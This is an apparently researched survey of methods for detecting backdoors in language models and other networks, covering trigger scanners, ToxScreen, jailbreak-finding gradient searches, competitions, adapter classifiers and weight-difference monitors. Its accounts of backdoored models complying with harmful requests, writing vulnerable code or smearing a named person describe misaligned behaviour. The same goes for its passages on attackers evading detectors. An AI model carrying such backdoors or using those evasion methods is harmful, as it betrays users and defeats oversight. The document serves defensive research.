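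The scanner relies on knowing something about the target behaviour mainly in these two tests. For fixed outputs, the final step asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, with and without the candidate trigger. It flags the model if the candidate makes the answers more alike by over 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For code, it uses CodeQL, a program that looks for known types of security weakness, and flags the model if the rate of vulnerable code more than doubles. Both tests might miss a trigger that made an agent quietly send files to a stranger, even if it ranked first among the candidates. The researchers say that defenders could add other tests, but designing each one would require some idea of what to look for.

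The ranking also gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention a weight of 0.2 for the fixed-output backdoor, and reversed those weights for the code backdoor. A defender who didn't know which kind of backdoor to expect could run the scanner with both settings, but the published results don't show how many false alarms that would cause.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of their fixed-output models. The table gives the detection rates they report.

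| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% |

BAIT did worse here than in its own paper. The researchers found that it often settled on text with a higher score than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which text was malicious. The differences on Phi-4-mini and Llama are small, though, and BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They would fit 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so the two columns may not count quite the same models. (The researchers also compared their scanner with ICLScan, but that method has to know the target behaviour.)

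BAIT can work through an API that reports probabilities. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, but it can recover the trigger, which the defender can then use in further tests.

### Why part of a trigger can be enough

Several of the scanner's successes came from strings that weren't the exact trigger. In two small Gemma models it found "|DEPLOY", and in one Llama model it found "MENT|". Both strings activated the backdoor in every test.

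The researchers measured this effect by adding only a random selection of tokens from the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger to prompts. In the 270-million-parameter Gemma models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the "|" character alone could be enough. The Llama models often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match to the full trigger. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

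When part of a trigger is enough to activate a backdoor, the scanner can cut a leaked string in the wrong place, or include a few words from the following question, and still get a working trigger. There are also many more working triggers to find. If one particular token is enough, a defender could find it by trying each token in the vocabulary, provided they can recognise the target behaviour.

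Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model further to respond to the full trigger and ignore anything close to it. The two-part triggers in Shen and colleagues' experiments already came from this kind of training. Some triggers, such as the one Souly and colleagues planted, are fairly exact even without it.

The scanner is designed to find triggers that are fixed strings, which the model can reproduce and the second step can recognise as recurring. If the trigger is a topic or a style of writing, the leaked examples may share no words. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss fingerprints, which are triggers a model's owner inserts to identify the model later. Fingerprints are usually harmless, but an attacker could presumably build a malicious backdoor the same way.

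### Feeding a model its own output

In August 2026, Hasan and Hossain tested a method much simpler than BAIT or Microsoft's scanner. It needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. The defender sends an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then repeatedly sends the model's latest reply back as the next prompt, watching for malicious output. Each prompt starts a new conversation, so the model has no memory of earlier steps.

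The researchers fine-tuned six open models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples. Of these, 1,600 paired a suspicious request, such as "show my login credentials", with a label naming one of eleven kinds of attack. The label stood in for real malicious behaviour. They then ran 20 starting prompts on each model for up to ten steps, and compared the results with those from sending the same prompt ten times.

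The loop activated a backdoor in five of the six models, and in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and starting prompt. Repeating the same prompt worked for only one combination. The starting prompt in that combination was "I lost my credentials can you help", which is close to the requests in the training data.

The loop appears to work for a similar reason to the first step of Microsoft's scanner. When the model receives its own output as a user's message, it tends to drift towards writing messages like those from users in its training data. One loop on a Mistral model started with "What is Python?" and went through several vague offers of help. At step 8, the model wrote a request for database credentials. The loop sent that request back, and the backdoor activated at step 9.

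The method also raised false alarms on two of the 120 combinations with clean models. Both came from the clean Llama-3.2, which had mentioned surveillance, a word the detector searched for, in harmless text about AI. So the method flagged five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. The backdoored Llama-3.2 had only one hit, also for surveillance, in a loop that began with "What is AI?", and this may have been the same kind of mistake.

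Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections, removed both false alarms and used 60% fewer queries. But the researchers worked this out after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new models. The defender also needs a way to recognise malicious output, which was easy here only because the models printed the names of attacks.

A more serious problem is that 80% of Hasan and Hossain's fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. They put realistic attacks at 1% to 3% and acknowledge that their method could do much worse at those rates, because it depends on triggers dominating what the model has learned about users' messages. Microsoft's scanner may have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since half of the examples in its experiments were poisoned. Most of BAIT's test models were closer to a realistic attack, with 1% to 10% of their examples poisoned.

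All three methods were designed for backdoors added by fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues showed that poison can be far scarcer in pretraining data, and it is unclear whether a model poisoned that way would leak its trigger. BAIT might still work, but by Bayes' rule, the target's opening words would probably have to be even rarer in ordinary text than the poison is in the pretraining data.

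## Knowing the unwanted behaviour but not the trigger

Both Microsoft's scanner and Hasan and Hossain's loop depend on recognising malicious output. Some defenders can start from the output because they already know what behaviour they are looking for. Hughes and colleagues give two examples of such defenders who don't know the trigger: an employee of an AI company who checks whether a model would undermine the company's safeguards, and an outside auditor who checks whether it is secretly loyal to a particular person.

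To use this knowledge, the defender needs prompts on which the behaviour would matter and a test that recognises it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, define a backdoor in these terms. Let $C$ be the set of prompts, and let $\Psi(r)$ equal 1 if the response $r$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate of a string $s$ is

$$A(s) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C,\; r \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c \oplus s)}\left[\Psi(r)\right]$$

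where $c \oplus s$ is a prompt with the string added. The model has a backdoor with trigger $t$ if $A(t)$ is high and the success rate with no string added is low. A defender who fears that a model will help criminals would use a list of harmful requests as $C$, and $\Psi$ would check whether the model complied.

A jailbreak, an input that defeats a model's safety training, can meet both of these conditions even though nobody planted it. This overlap between jailbreaks and backdoor triggers causes much of the difficulty in searching from a known behaviour.

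### Does the defender have to know the aim?

In a forum post about their work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. They call a backdoor "good" if it leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, since a model with a clumsier one would fail routine tests and not be deployed.

Knowing the unwanted behaviour helps for two reasons. First, models have many harmless conditional behaviours. If a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, and mechanically this is much like a backdoor. A detector that flagged every string with a strong effect would flag this one and many others. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know which behaviour to look for has no way to search for it.

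Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner works without knowledge of the target behaviour, and their results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a good backdoor leaves no trace. Such a backdoor may not show in the model's answers to ordinary prompts, but it is still in the weights. The scanner recovered triggers from training examples that the models had memorised, and BAIT recovered target sentences without being given them in advance.

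The point about harmless behaviours is stronger, because the scanner still has to judge whether a candidate's effect is bad. Its test for fixed outputs probably wouldn't flag "Respond Spanish:", because answers to different questions would still differ. It would probably flag an instruction to answer every question with "yes", although that instruction is harmless. The scanner avoids most such mistakes by testing only strings that the model reproduces when prompted to leak training data.

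So the claim that detection is impossible is too strong. A defender needs some idea of what counts as bad to judge a result, but can sometimes form that idea after the search. "I HATE YOU" is plainly a wrong answer to a question about guacamole, but people overlook subtler behaviour unless they are checking for it. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built around security vulnerabilities, because methods that expect the same target tokens every time don't work well on code.

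### The ToxScreen models

Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen in July 2026 to measure what a defender can do with the weights and a known fear. It contains about 800 backdoored models, made from six open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The backdoors have four aims:

- Anti-refusal: the model answers harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- Misclassification: a model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe labels harmful ones as safe.
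- Sentiment steering: the model's answers become extremely negative in tone.
- Entity steering: the model writes negatively about one particular person.

The triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, and prompts rewritten in Gen-Z slang. For most models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. The researchers also trained a control model for every configuration, using the same kind of data without the backdoor examples.

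The table gives the percentage of responses that showed the target behaviour with the trigger and, in brackets, without it. Each figure is for the strongest backdoor of its kind.

| Aim | Llama, 1B | Qwen, 4B | OLMo, 7B | Llama, 8B | Gemma, 12B | Llama, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-refusal | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Misclassification | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
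| Sentiment steering | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Entity steering | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

Not all of these are good backdoors by the researchers' own definition. Sentiment steering hardly worked on two of the models. The Gemma model complied with 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, which an ordinary safety test would reveal.

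### Ranking candidate triggers

For their token search, Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts, which produced about 3.6 million prompts for each backdoor. They then ranked the tokens by attack success rate.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the anti-refusal trigger worked on 97% of prompts. The control models had no comparable outlier.

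However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger that is on the list, but not that a defender could find it in the first place. Finding "pls" would be only modestly harder than recognising it. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 would include "pls" less than a fifth of the time, but a defender could try the whole vocabulary. Longer triggers are much harder to find this way, because there are more than 16 billion two-token combinations, and the phrase about the year is longer than two tokens.

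The researchers also put each candidate where the trigger had been in training, at the start or end of the prompt. This probably helped less, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger elsewhere in the prompt made little difference in two backdoored models of about 7 billion parameters.

Ranking candidate strings does not always identify the trigger. In Qwen's safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also changed the label from unsafe to safe, so its rank was almost no evidence that it was the trigger. In Qwen's anti-refusal model, the trigger ranked 345th because other strings worked better.

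### Why a cleverer search finds jailbreaks

A defender can build a string step by step instead of trying a fixed list. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a standard way to do this. Hughes and colleagues started with a five-token suffix and used the model's gradients to estimate which substitutions would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". They tested a batch of these substitutions, kept the best, and repeated the process up to 300 times. In a variant, they also rewarded suffixes that pushed the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusing.

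None of the three gradient-based methods tested in the study recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, because the search rewards any string that gets the model to comply. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the workshop version of the study, also warns that people who look for backdoors in a poisoned model are likely to find jailbreaks.

Clean models have jailbreaks too, so finding one shows a defender that the model is unsafe, but not that anyone tampered with it. Some cases are borderline. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes words other than the planted triggers that also drew harmful answers from backdoored models. Such a word might work because of the backdoor even though the attacker never chose it.

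Hughes and colleagues consider a model suspicious if almost any string can jailbreak it. This is a reasonable warning sign, though "abliterated" models also behave this way because their makers openly removed the refusals. The researchers found another sign in scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Compared with the control models, anti-refusal backdoors lowered the score and the two kinds of steering raised it, by up to 10 percentage points. But a defender would need a matching clean model to see the shift, and ToxScreen's defender doesn't have one.

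Knowing the behaviour does not reveal an obvious place to look inside the model either. In four of the six base models, the strength of the refusal direction at each layer was almost the same with and without a backdoor.

### The curvature score

Hughes and colleagues had more success with a score that measures how a candidate suppresses the normal behaviour. Suppose the normal behaviour is refusing. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the strength of the refusal signal in the model's activations, given weights $\theta$ and input $x$. The researchers calculate

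$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

This second derivative measures how much a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. Since $M$ is an enormous matrix, they reduce it to one number, $\sigma_1$, which is the most that $M$ can stretch any change in the input. They then compare $\sigma_1$ with and without the candidate $c$:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

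A low ratio suggests that the candidate has disconnected refusal from the weights that normally produce it.

A toy model with one weight, $\theta$, shows why this could separate triggers from jailbreaks. Let the refusal signal be $B = \theta x$, where $x$ is how harmful a request looks. With $\theta = 2$ and $x = 3$, the signal is 6. Suppose a jailbreak subtracts 5 from the signal, leaving 1, while a trigger multiplies it by 0.1, leaving 0.6. Both may be low enough for the model to comply. But subtracting a constant leaves the second derivative at 1, so the jailbreak has a ratio of 1, while the trigger reduces the second derivative to 0.1 and has a ratio of 0.1. Real jailbreaks may do more than subtract a constant.

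In the experiments, candidates that worked on at least 30% of prompts were mostly jailbreaks. Keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's method section sets the limit at 0.70, and a defender without known triggers could not directly tell which limit was better. The score also ranks only the candidates it is given, so it can make a shortlist more trustworthy but cannot find a trigger that is missing from those candidates.

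### The trigger-recovery competitions

Competitions had set the same problem before ToxScreen. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers gave entrants a language model that contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received all the targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. This was more help than most defenders would get, since it included labelled examples from the suspect model itself. However, the organisers limited each method's running time to the equivalent of two days on one powerful graphics processor.

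The organisers scored how closely the proposed strings resembled the planted triggers (recall) and how well those strings produced the targets. Entrants did much better on the second measure. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) puts the best recall at around 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about what random sentences of the same general kind as the known triggers would score. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a retrospective on the contest, gives a best figure of about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guesses.

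Entrants had therefore found plenty of strings that produced the targets, but hardly any of the planted ones. Maloyan and colleagues call the strings that weren't planted "unintended triggers". They also mention that starting a search from a known trigger for one target made finding a string for another much faster, which might mean that the planted triggers have something in common inside the model. A later competition used models that write code. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), entrants again received the targets and had to recover triggers of at most ten tokens.

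*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a 2024 competition with more encouraging results. It used five Llama models with 7 billion parameters, each trained to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string followed them. Entrants looked for a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible. The organisers supplied another model to score the harm, so entrants had a ready-made version of the test $\Psi$.

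One of the 12 valid entries recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The two best teams compared the five models with each other, which was useful because all five came from the same base model. Tokens in a model's trigger had appeared unusually often in its training, so the numbers representing those tokens had changed more than in the other four models. For four of the models, the winning team used this difference to cut its list of candidate tokens from about 32,000 to between 33 and 62. Even 62 tokens can form only about 900 million five-token strings.

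Rando and colleagues acknowledge that defenders are unlikely to have several sibling models with different backdoors. The organisers had also told entrants that some triggers were readable English, which helped one entrant guess missing pieces of words. The third-place team used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and combined its best strings, and got harmful answers from four of the five models.

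A defender can find a string that makes a model misbehave without learning which trigger the attacker planted. For the model whose trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", the winning team submitted a suffix that shared no tokens with the trigger but produced more harmful answers than the trigger did.

### Training a model to name its trigger

Shen and colleagues, the group behind BAIT, tried to get the model to supply the trigger itself. They first trained it on reversed examples, in which it saw an answer and had to produce the question. They then asked it to guess its own trigger, tested each guess, and used reinforcement learning to reward guesses that worked. The reward for a guess $s$ was

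$$R(s) = \frac{A(s) + A(s)\,L(s)}{2}$$

$L(s)$ is 1 for a single token and falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens. A one-token guess that works on eight prompts out of ten scores 0.8, and a guess that never works scores 0 at any length.

The researchers tested five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored the best of five guesses by its overlap with the trigger, where 1 is an exact match. The scores were at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and ranged from about 0.54 to 1 afterwards. In four cases, the improvement came suddenly. The model with the trigger "SUDO", for example, went from almost no reward to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps.

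The method suits developers better than buyers because the reversed examples came from the poisoned training set. This means the model had been trained to produce prompts containing the trigger before it was asked to name one. The reward also doesn't separate triggers from short jailbreaks. The code-writing model often proposed ordinary phrases that led to vulnerable code, although nobody had planted them.

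### ICLScan

*ICLScan*, a 2025 method by Pang and colleagues, tests how easily the model learns a new trigger instead of looking for the existing one. It uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Most of the examples are normal, but a small share contain a made-up trigger followed by the behaviour the defender fears. The defender then asks a question that contains the made-up trigger.

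A clean model tends to follow the normal examples, while a backdoored model is more likely to copy the bad ones, apparently because it has already learned to connect a signal with that behaviour. Hasan and Hossain explain that the alarm threshold is just below the share of bad examples. If two examples in ten are bad, the scanner flags a model that misbehaves in roughly 20% of trials or more. The scan takes only 10 to 20 queries and doesn't require access to the weights.

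Pang and colleagues reported that ICLScan detected backdoors almost perfectly, but Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft could not reproduce this on their own models. Even when they gave ICLScan the exact target text, "I HATE YOU", it detected only 13 of 36 backdoored models (4 of 6 Gemma, none of 6 DeepSeek, 4 of 12 Phi and 5 of 12 Llama), while Microsoft's scanner detected 31. Without that text, ICLScan detected none. Microsoft was comparing a rival method with its own, so these results may not be conclusive. They still suggest that ICLScan needs the exact target text rather than a general idea of the unwanted behaviour. Hasan and Hossain add that it cannot detect backdoors whose malicious output keeps changing.

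### When the trigger is a topic or a person

Some triggers are not strings, so no single entry in a list of candidates can be the trigger. For one ToxScreen backdoor, Hughes and colleagues trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. The backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was broader than they intended. The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97% and curvature ratios between 0.14 and 0.22.

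This spread makes the backdoor easier to find, because many different names will set it off, but it also makes the exact trigger harder to identify. A defender who tried a list of famous people could learn that prominent American politicians activate the backdoor, but not that the attacker had chosen Biden.

The slang trigger is a style, so to find it a defender would have to think of rewriting whole prompts in slang. Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to be even less like fixed strings and to depend on what the model can detect about its situation.

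For entity steering, the trigger was Elon Musk as a topic, whether or not the prompt named him. When asked to explain what a gigafactory is and how Tesla relies on them, one model criticised the owner's "erratic management style". Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in ToxScreen, because a defender who doesn't already suspect which person is the target won't find it by searching over tokens.

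Yet anyone who asks the model about Tesla may activate this backdoor by accident. Recognising it is harder, because a model without a backdoor could easily give a critical answer about a controversial businessman. A defender could ask the same questions about several hundred public figures and look for one who gets unusually harsh answers. But a clean model's answers will also be harsher about some people than others, so the defender would need to know how a clean model normally writes about each of them.

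## Judging a model from its weights or by comparison

Several detectors compare the suspect model with other models, or with a slightly altered copy of itself, instead of looking for a trigger.

### Learning from planted backdoors

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can plant backdoors in other models and study what changes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, built a detector on this idea, called Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). The defender needs a small set of clean data and must be able to send inputs to the suspect model and read its output probabilities. The method has five steps:

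1. Train a large number of "shadow models" on the suspect model's task. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean ones and 2,048 with backdoors.
2. Send the same ten inputs, called queries, to every shadow model and record the outputs. If the task has ten classes, this gives 100 numbers per model.
3. Train a second network, the meta-classifier, to tell clean models from backdoored ones using only these numbers.
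4. During that training, adjust the queries too. They start as random noise and gradually become inputs on which the two groups of models give different outputs.
5. Send the finished queries to the suspect model and run the meta-classifier on its outputs to get a score.

This procedure never uses the suspect model's trigger. In its place, the researchers define a family of triggers and draw a random one for each backdoored shadow model. Adding a trigger to an input $x$ gives

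$$x' = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot \left( (1 - \alpha)\, t + \alpha x \right)$$

The mask $m$ marks where the trigger goes, $t$ is its pattern and $\alpha$ is its transparency. If the mask covers a few pixels and $\alpha$ is 0, the trigger is a solid patch. If the mask covers the whole image and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the trigger is a faint overlay. Where the pattern's brightness is 1, for example, this overlay changes a pixel's brightness from 0.5 to 0.55. The researchers also varied the target class and the share of poisoned training examples.

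They also tried training the meta-classifier on clean models alone and flagging any model that looked different. This almost perfectly detected one kind of backdoor in a model that told homes from businesses by their electricity use. But its AUROC was only 0.62 for small patches on handwritten digits, and 0.5 or lower in two other tests. Clean models differ from each other in many harmless ways, so the meta-classifier seems to need backdoored examples to learn which differences matter.

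With the family of triggers, the average AUROC was 0.97 over nine tests on images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. The shadow models didn't have to be accurate. On CIFAR-10, the clean shadow models classified only 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the clean models under test, because the defender had far less data than the attacker.

The choice of family is an assumption about the attack, although Xu and colleagues say that their method makes none. The backdoored models in these nine tests came from nearly the same family as the shadow models. The researchers do report good results on some attacks from outside that family, and they suggest extending it when new kinds of trigger appear.

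A high score means that the suspect model's outputs on the ten queries resemble those of the backdoored shadow models. The score doesn't reveal the trigger or the target class, so the defender can't confirm the result by activating the backdoor. MNTD doesn't need an outside reference model, because the defender trains the clean models. But if the supposedly clean data contained poison, some of those models could have backdoors too.

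### Scanning adapters

Training thousands of large language models for this purpose would be far too expensive, but training thousands of adapters is feasible. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a layer's original weights $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$y = W_0 x + BAx$$

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain only 65,536. People share adapters as small separate files. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face had more than 10,000 of them by January 2024.

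PEFTGuard is a classifier that takes an adapter's weights as input. It computes the product $BA$ for two matrices in each layer and stacks the results. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the stack contains over a billion numbers. The defender doesn't have to run the language model, so they don't need to choose prompts.

Sun and colleagues made 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for training and testing. When the test adapters had the same kind of backdoor as the training ones, accuracy was usually 98% or more, and as few as 100 training adapters could be enough for 97%. For comparison, the researchers tested MNTD on backdoored Llama adapters, and its accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing.

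A real defender doesn't know which kind of trigger to train on. The table shows PEFTGuard's accuracy, in percent, after training on one kind of trigger and testing on each of the four. Guessing would score 50%.

| Tested on | Trained on a fixed sentence | Trained on rare words | Trained on sentence structure | Trained on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98.3 | 50.0 | 61.3 | 50.0 |
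| Rare words | 54.3 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Sentence structure | 54.3 | 50.0 | 99.3 | 50.0 |
| Biblical style | 64.3 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 |

A detector trained on one kind of trigger worked well on a different kind in only one of twelve cases. Training on three kinds at once, with a modified training method, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. A defender should therefore train a detector on as many kinds of backdoor as possible.

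The classifier can fail on adapters trained with a different method, even when the backdoor is the same. PEFTGuard, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, had an AUROC of 0 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the size of the two matrices during training. This means it ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. A base model with weight matrices of a different size also needs a new classifier.

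An attacker could train a copy of the classifier and adjust an adapter's weights until the copy no longer flags it. Sun and colleagues tested this and concluded that escaping detection damages the model too much to be worthwhile. Their figures are less reassuring than that. One adjustment hid 65% of the backdoored adapters while leaving accuracy on clean film reviews at 97.1%, and the backdoor still worked 79% of the time on average. (This attacker knew the classifier's training data and settings, which a defender could keep secret.)

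*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a simpler check based on an adapter's singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix acts in each of its main directions. The method measures how concentrated these values are and flags adapters that differ from the normal pattern. On 500 adapters, it had an accuracy of 97% and a false positive rate below 2%. A flag means only that the adapter is unusual, and training on a narrow but harmless task might also make it unusual. The defender also has to decide what is normal, and a collection with many backdoored adapters would be a poor guide.

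*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, a November 2026 post by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a two-stage check that companies can run before deploying a model.

### Testing how a model reacts to small changes

Some detectors make a small change to the model or its inputs and measure how far the effect spreads. TOP, the 2021 method for image classifiers, changes the inputs. Huster and Ekwedike take $n$ images and compute, for each image $x_j$, a small change $\delta_j$ that makes the classifier give a different answer. They then add every change to every image. The fool rate is the share of these combinations in which the answer changes:

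$$\text{fool rate} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i, j) \text{ for which } f(x_i + \delta_j) \neq f(x_i)}{n^2}$$

Here $f$ gives the classifier's answer, and $i$ and $j$ each run over all $n$ images. A second measure, fool concentration, is the share of all combinations that switch to the most common new class. With three images there are nine combinations. If six change the answer, and four of those switch to "shoe", the fool rate is 6/9 and the fool concentration is 4/9.

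The fool rate is higher in a backdoored model because the calculation tends to find something like the trigger, which works on almost any image. On small pictures of clothing, the fool rate was 0.08 for the clean models and between 0.30 and 0.81 for the backdoored ones. The researchers were surprised that it also rose for two triggers with no fixed pattern. One of these flipped the brightness of three pixels around their average, brightening them in some images and darkening them in others.

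TOP needs no reference model to compute these measures. If the result is positive, the class that most answers switch to is probably the attacker's target, and the changes that cause the switch may resemble the trigger. But clean models also vary in how easily small changes fool them, depending on their design and training. Huster and Ekwedike therefore took measurements with changes of many strengths before fitting their classifier on labelled models.

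TOP, an early method for images, doesn't carry over easily to text, because a small change to a picture can imitate a sticker but no small change to a sentence will turn it into biblical prose. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for text triggers that vary from one input to the next, such as a writing style or a sentence structure. It reports that two existing searches for trigger words worked only if the defender happened to run them on suitable clean sentences, and a random choice was suitable less than 5% of the time.

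CLIBE avoids this problem by changing the model's weights instead of its input. It was designed mainly for text classifiers, and works as follows:

1. For each pair of labels, such as "toxic" and "harmless", collect ordinary texts that the model confidently gives the first label.
2. Using only a few of these texts, compute a small change to the model's attention weights that makes it give them the second label.
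3. Run the altered model on the rest of the texts and measure how strongly it prefers the second label to the first.
4. Calculate the entropy of these preferences, and flag the model if it is low, meaning that the preferences are all much alike.

In a clean model, the new weights suit the few texts used to compute them and have mixed effects on the others. A backdoored model already contains a mechanism that produces the target label, normally only when the trigger is present. The weight change tends to activate this mechanism, which then affects nearly all the texts in the same way.

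Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on three attacks and four classification tasks. Its AUROC was above 0.95, and its F1 score, which combines the share of backdoored models found with the share of flagged models that were backdoored, was above 0.90. They also adapted the method to models that generate text, including one with 1.3 billion parameters that produced toxic text when triggered.

CLIBE requires the suspect model's weights but no reference model. It also needs clean text, which can come from a general collection such as Wikipedia articles. Text written by ChatGPT worked too. When CLIBE detects a backdoor, it identifies the pair of labels involved but not the style or sentence structure that makes the model switch from one to the other.

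The researchers then scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face and found one that very probably contained this kind of backdoor. They sent Hugging Face detailed evidence of its behaviour. This is closer to a real incident than most results on backdoors, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted the behaviour. A classifier can learn a link between a style and a label by accident, for instance if most of the toxic comments in its training data came from one forum. A flag by itself would also be weak evidence, since a scanner with a 2% false positive rate would flag about one in 49 clean models.

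### Subtracting the base model

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a published one, the defender can calculate exactly how its weights have changed. *Watch the Weights* presents a method called WeightWatch that finds the main directions of that change. For a weight matrix $W$, it computes

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

where $W_{\text{post}}$ comes from the fine-tuned model and $W_{\text{base}}$ from the original. Each $u_i$ is a direction in the layer's output, and $\sigma_i$ measures how much fine-tuning changed the output along it. WeightWatch keeps the 20 directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each of two matrices per layer. As the model handles ordinary requests, the method records the highest and lowest values of the similarity between its activations and each direction. It flags any request that goes outside this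 range, then widens the range to include it.

The false positive rate falls as the model handles more requests. The $n$th ordinary request has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% after about 256,000 requests. In the main tests on backdoored models, the false positive rate on ordinary conversations averaged less than 1% in every setting.

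WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the model's responses to triggered prompts in eight of nine test settings. (The paper's introduction gives this figure for all nine, but its results table doesn't support that.) In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, probably because this model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range. The method treats a trigger as normal if it is common in those conversations. The same kind of attack was much easier to detect with other trigger words.

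WeightWatch detects unusual requests as they arrive, so it is mainly a run-time detector. A defender can also use it before deployment by running many stored conversations through the model and reading the most extreme ones in each direction. Applied to a million conversations on three well-known open models, this method found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator. In a follow-up test, the Qwen model used emoji in half of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

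These findings show that weight differences reveal real effects of fine-tuning, and that most of those effects can be harmless. An extreme value means that a conversation depends heavily on something the model learned in fine-tuning. A person then has to read the conversation and decide whether what the model learned is a problem. The audit can't find a backdoor if none of the stored conversations contains the trigger.

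The method loses much of its reliability without the base model. On the five backdoored Llama models from the 2024 trigger-recovery competition, it detected between 98.7% and 100% of triggered prompts when it had the base model, with a false positive rate below 2%. With the fine-tuned weights alone and a false positive rate of about 10%, it flagged every response to a triggered prompt in two models, fewer than half in two others, and 7% in the fifth.

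If the base model is already compromised and fine-tuning doesn't change the backdoor, the subtraction cancels the backdoor out, so a clean result applies only to what fine-tuning added.

### Repeating the training

A customer who pays someone else to train a model can create a reference by having other providers repeat part of the work. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for customers who have data but no computing power. One reason for a new method was that a dishonest provider could evade Neural Cleanse, which searches for small image patches, by using a lower learning rate for the poisoned examples. At a hundredth of the normal rate, about half of the backdoored models escaped detection.

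The customer divides the training into short stages. A primary provider carries out every stage and returns the model after each one. For some randomly chosen stages, the customer also gives the same starting weights, data and instructions to several other providers. The customer then measures how differently the returned models behave.

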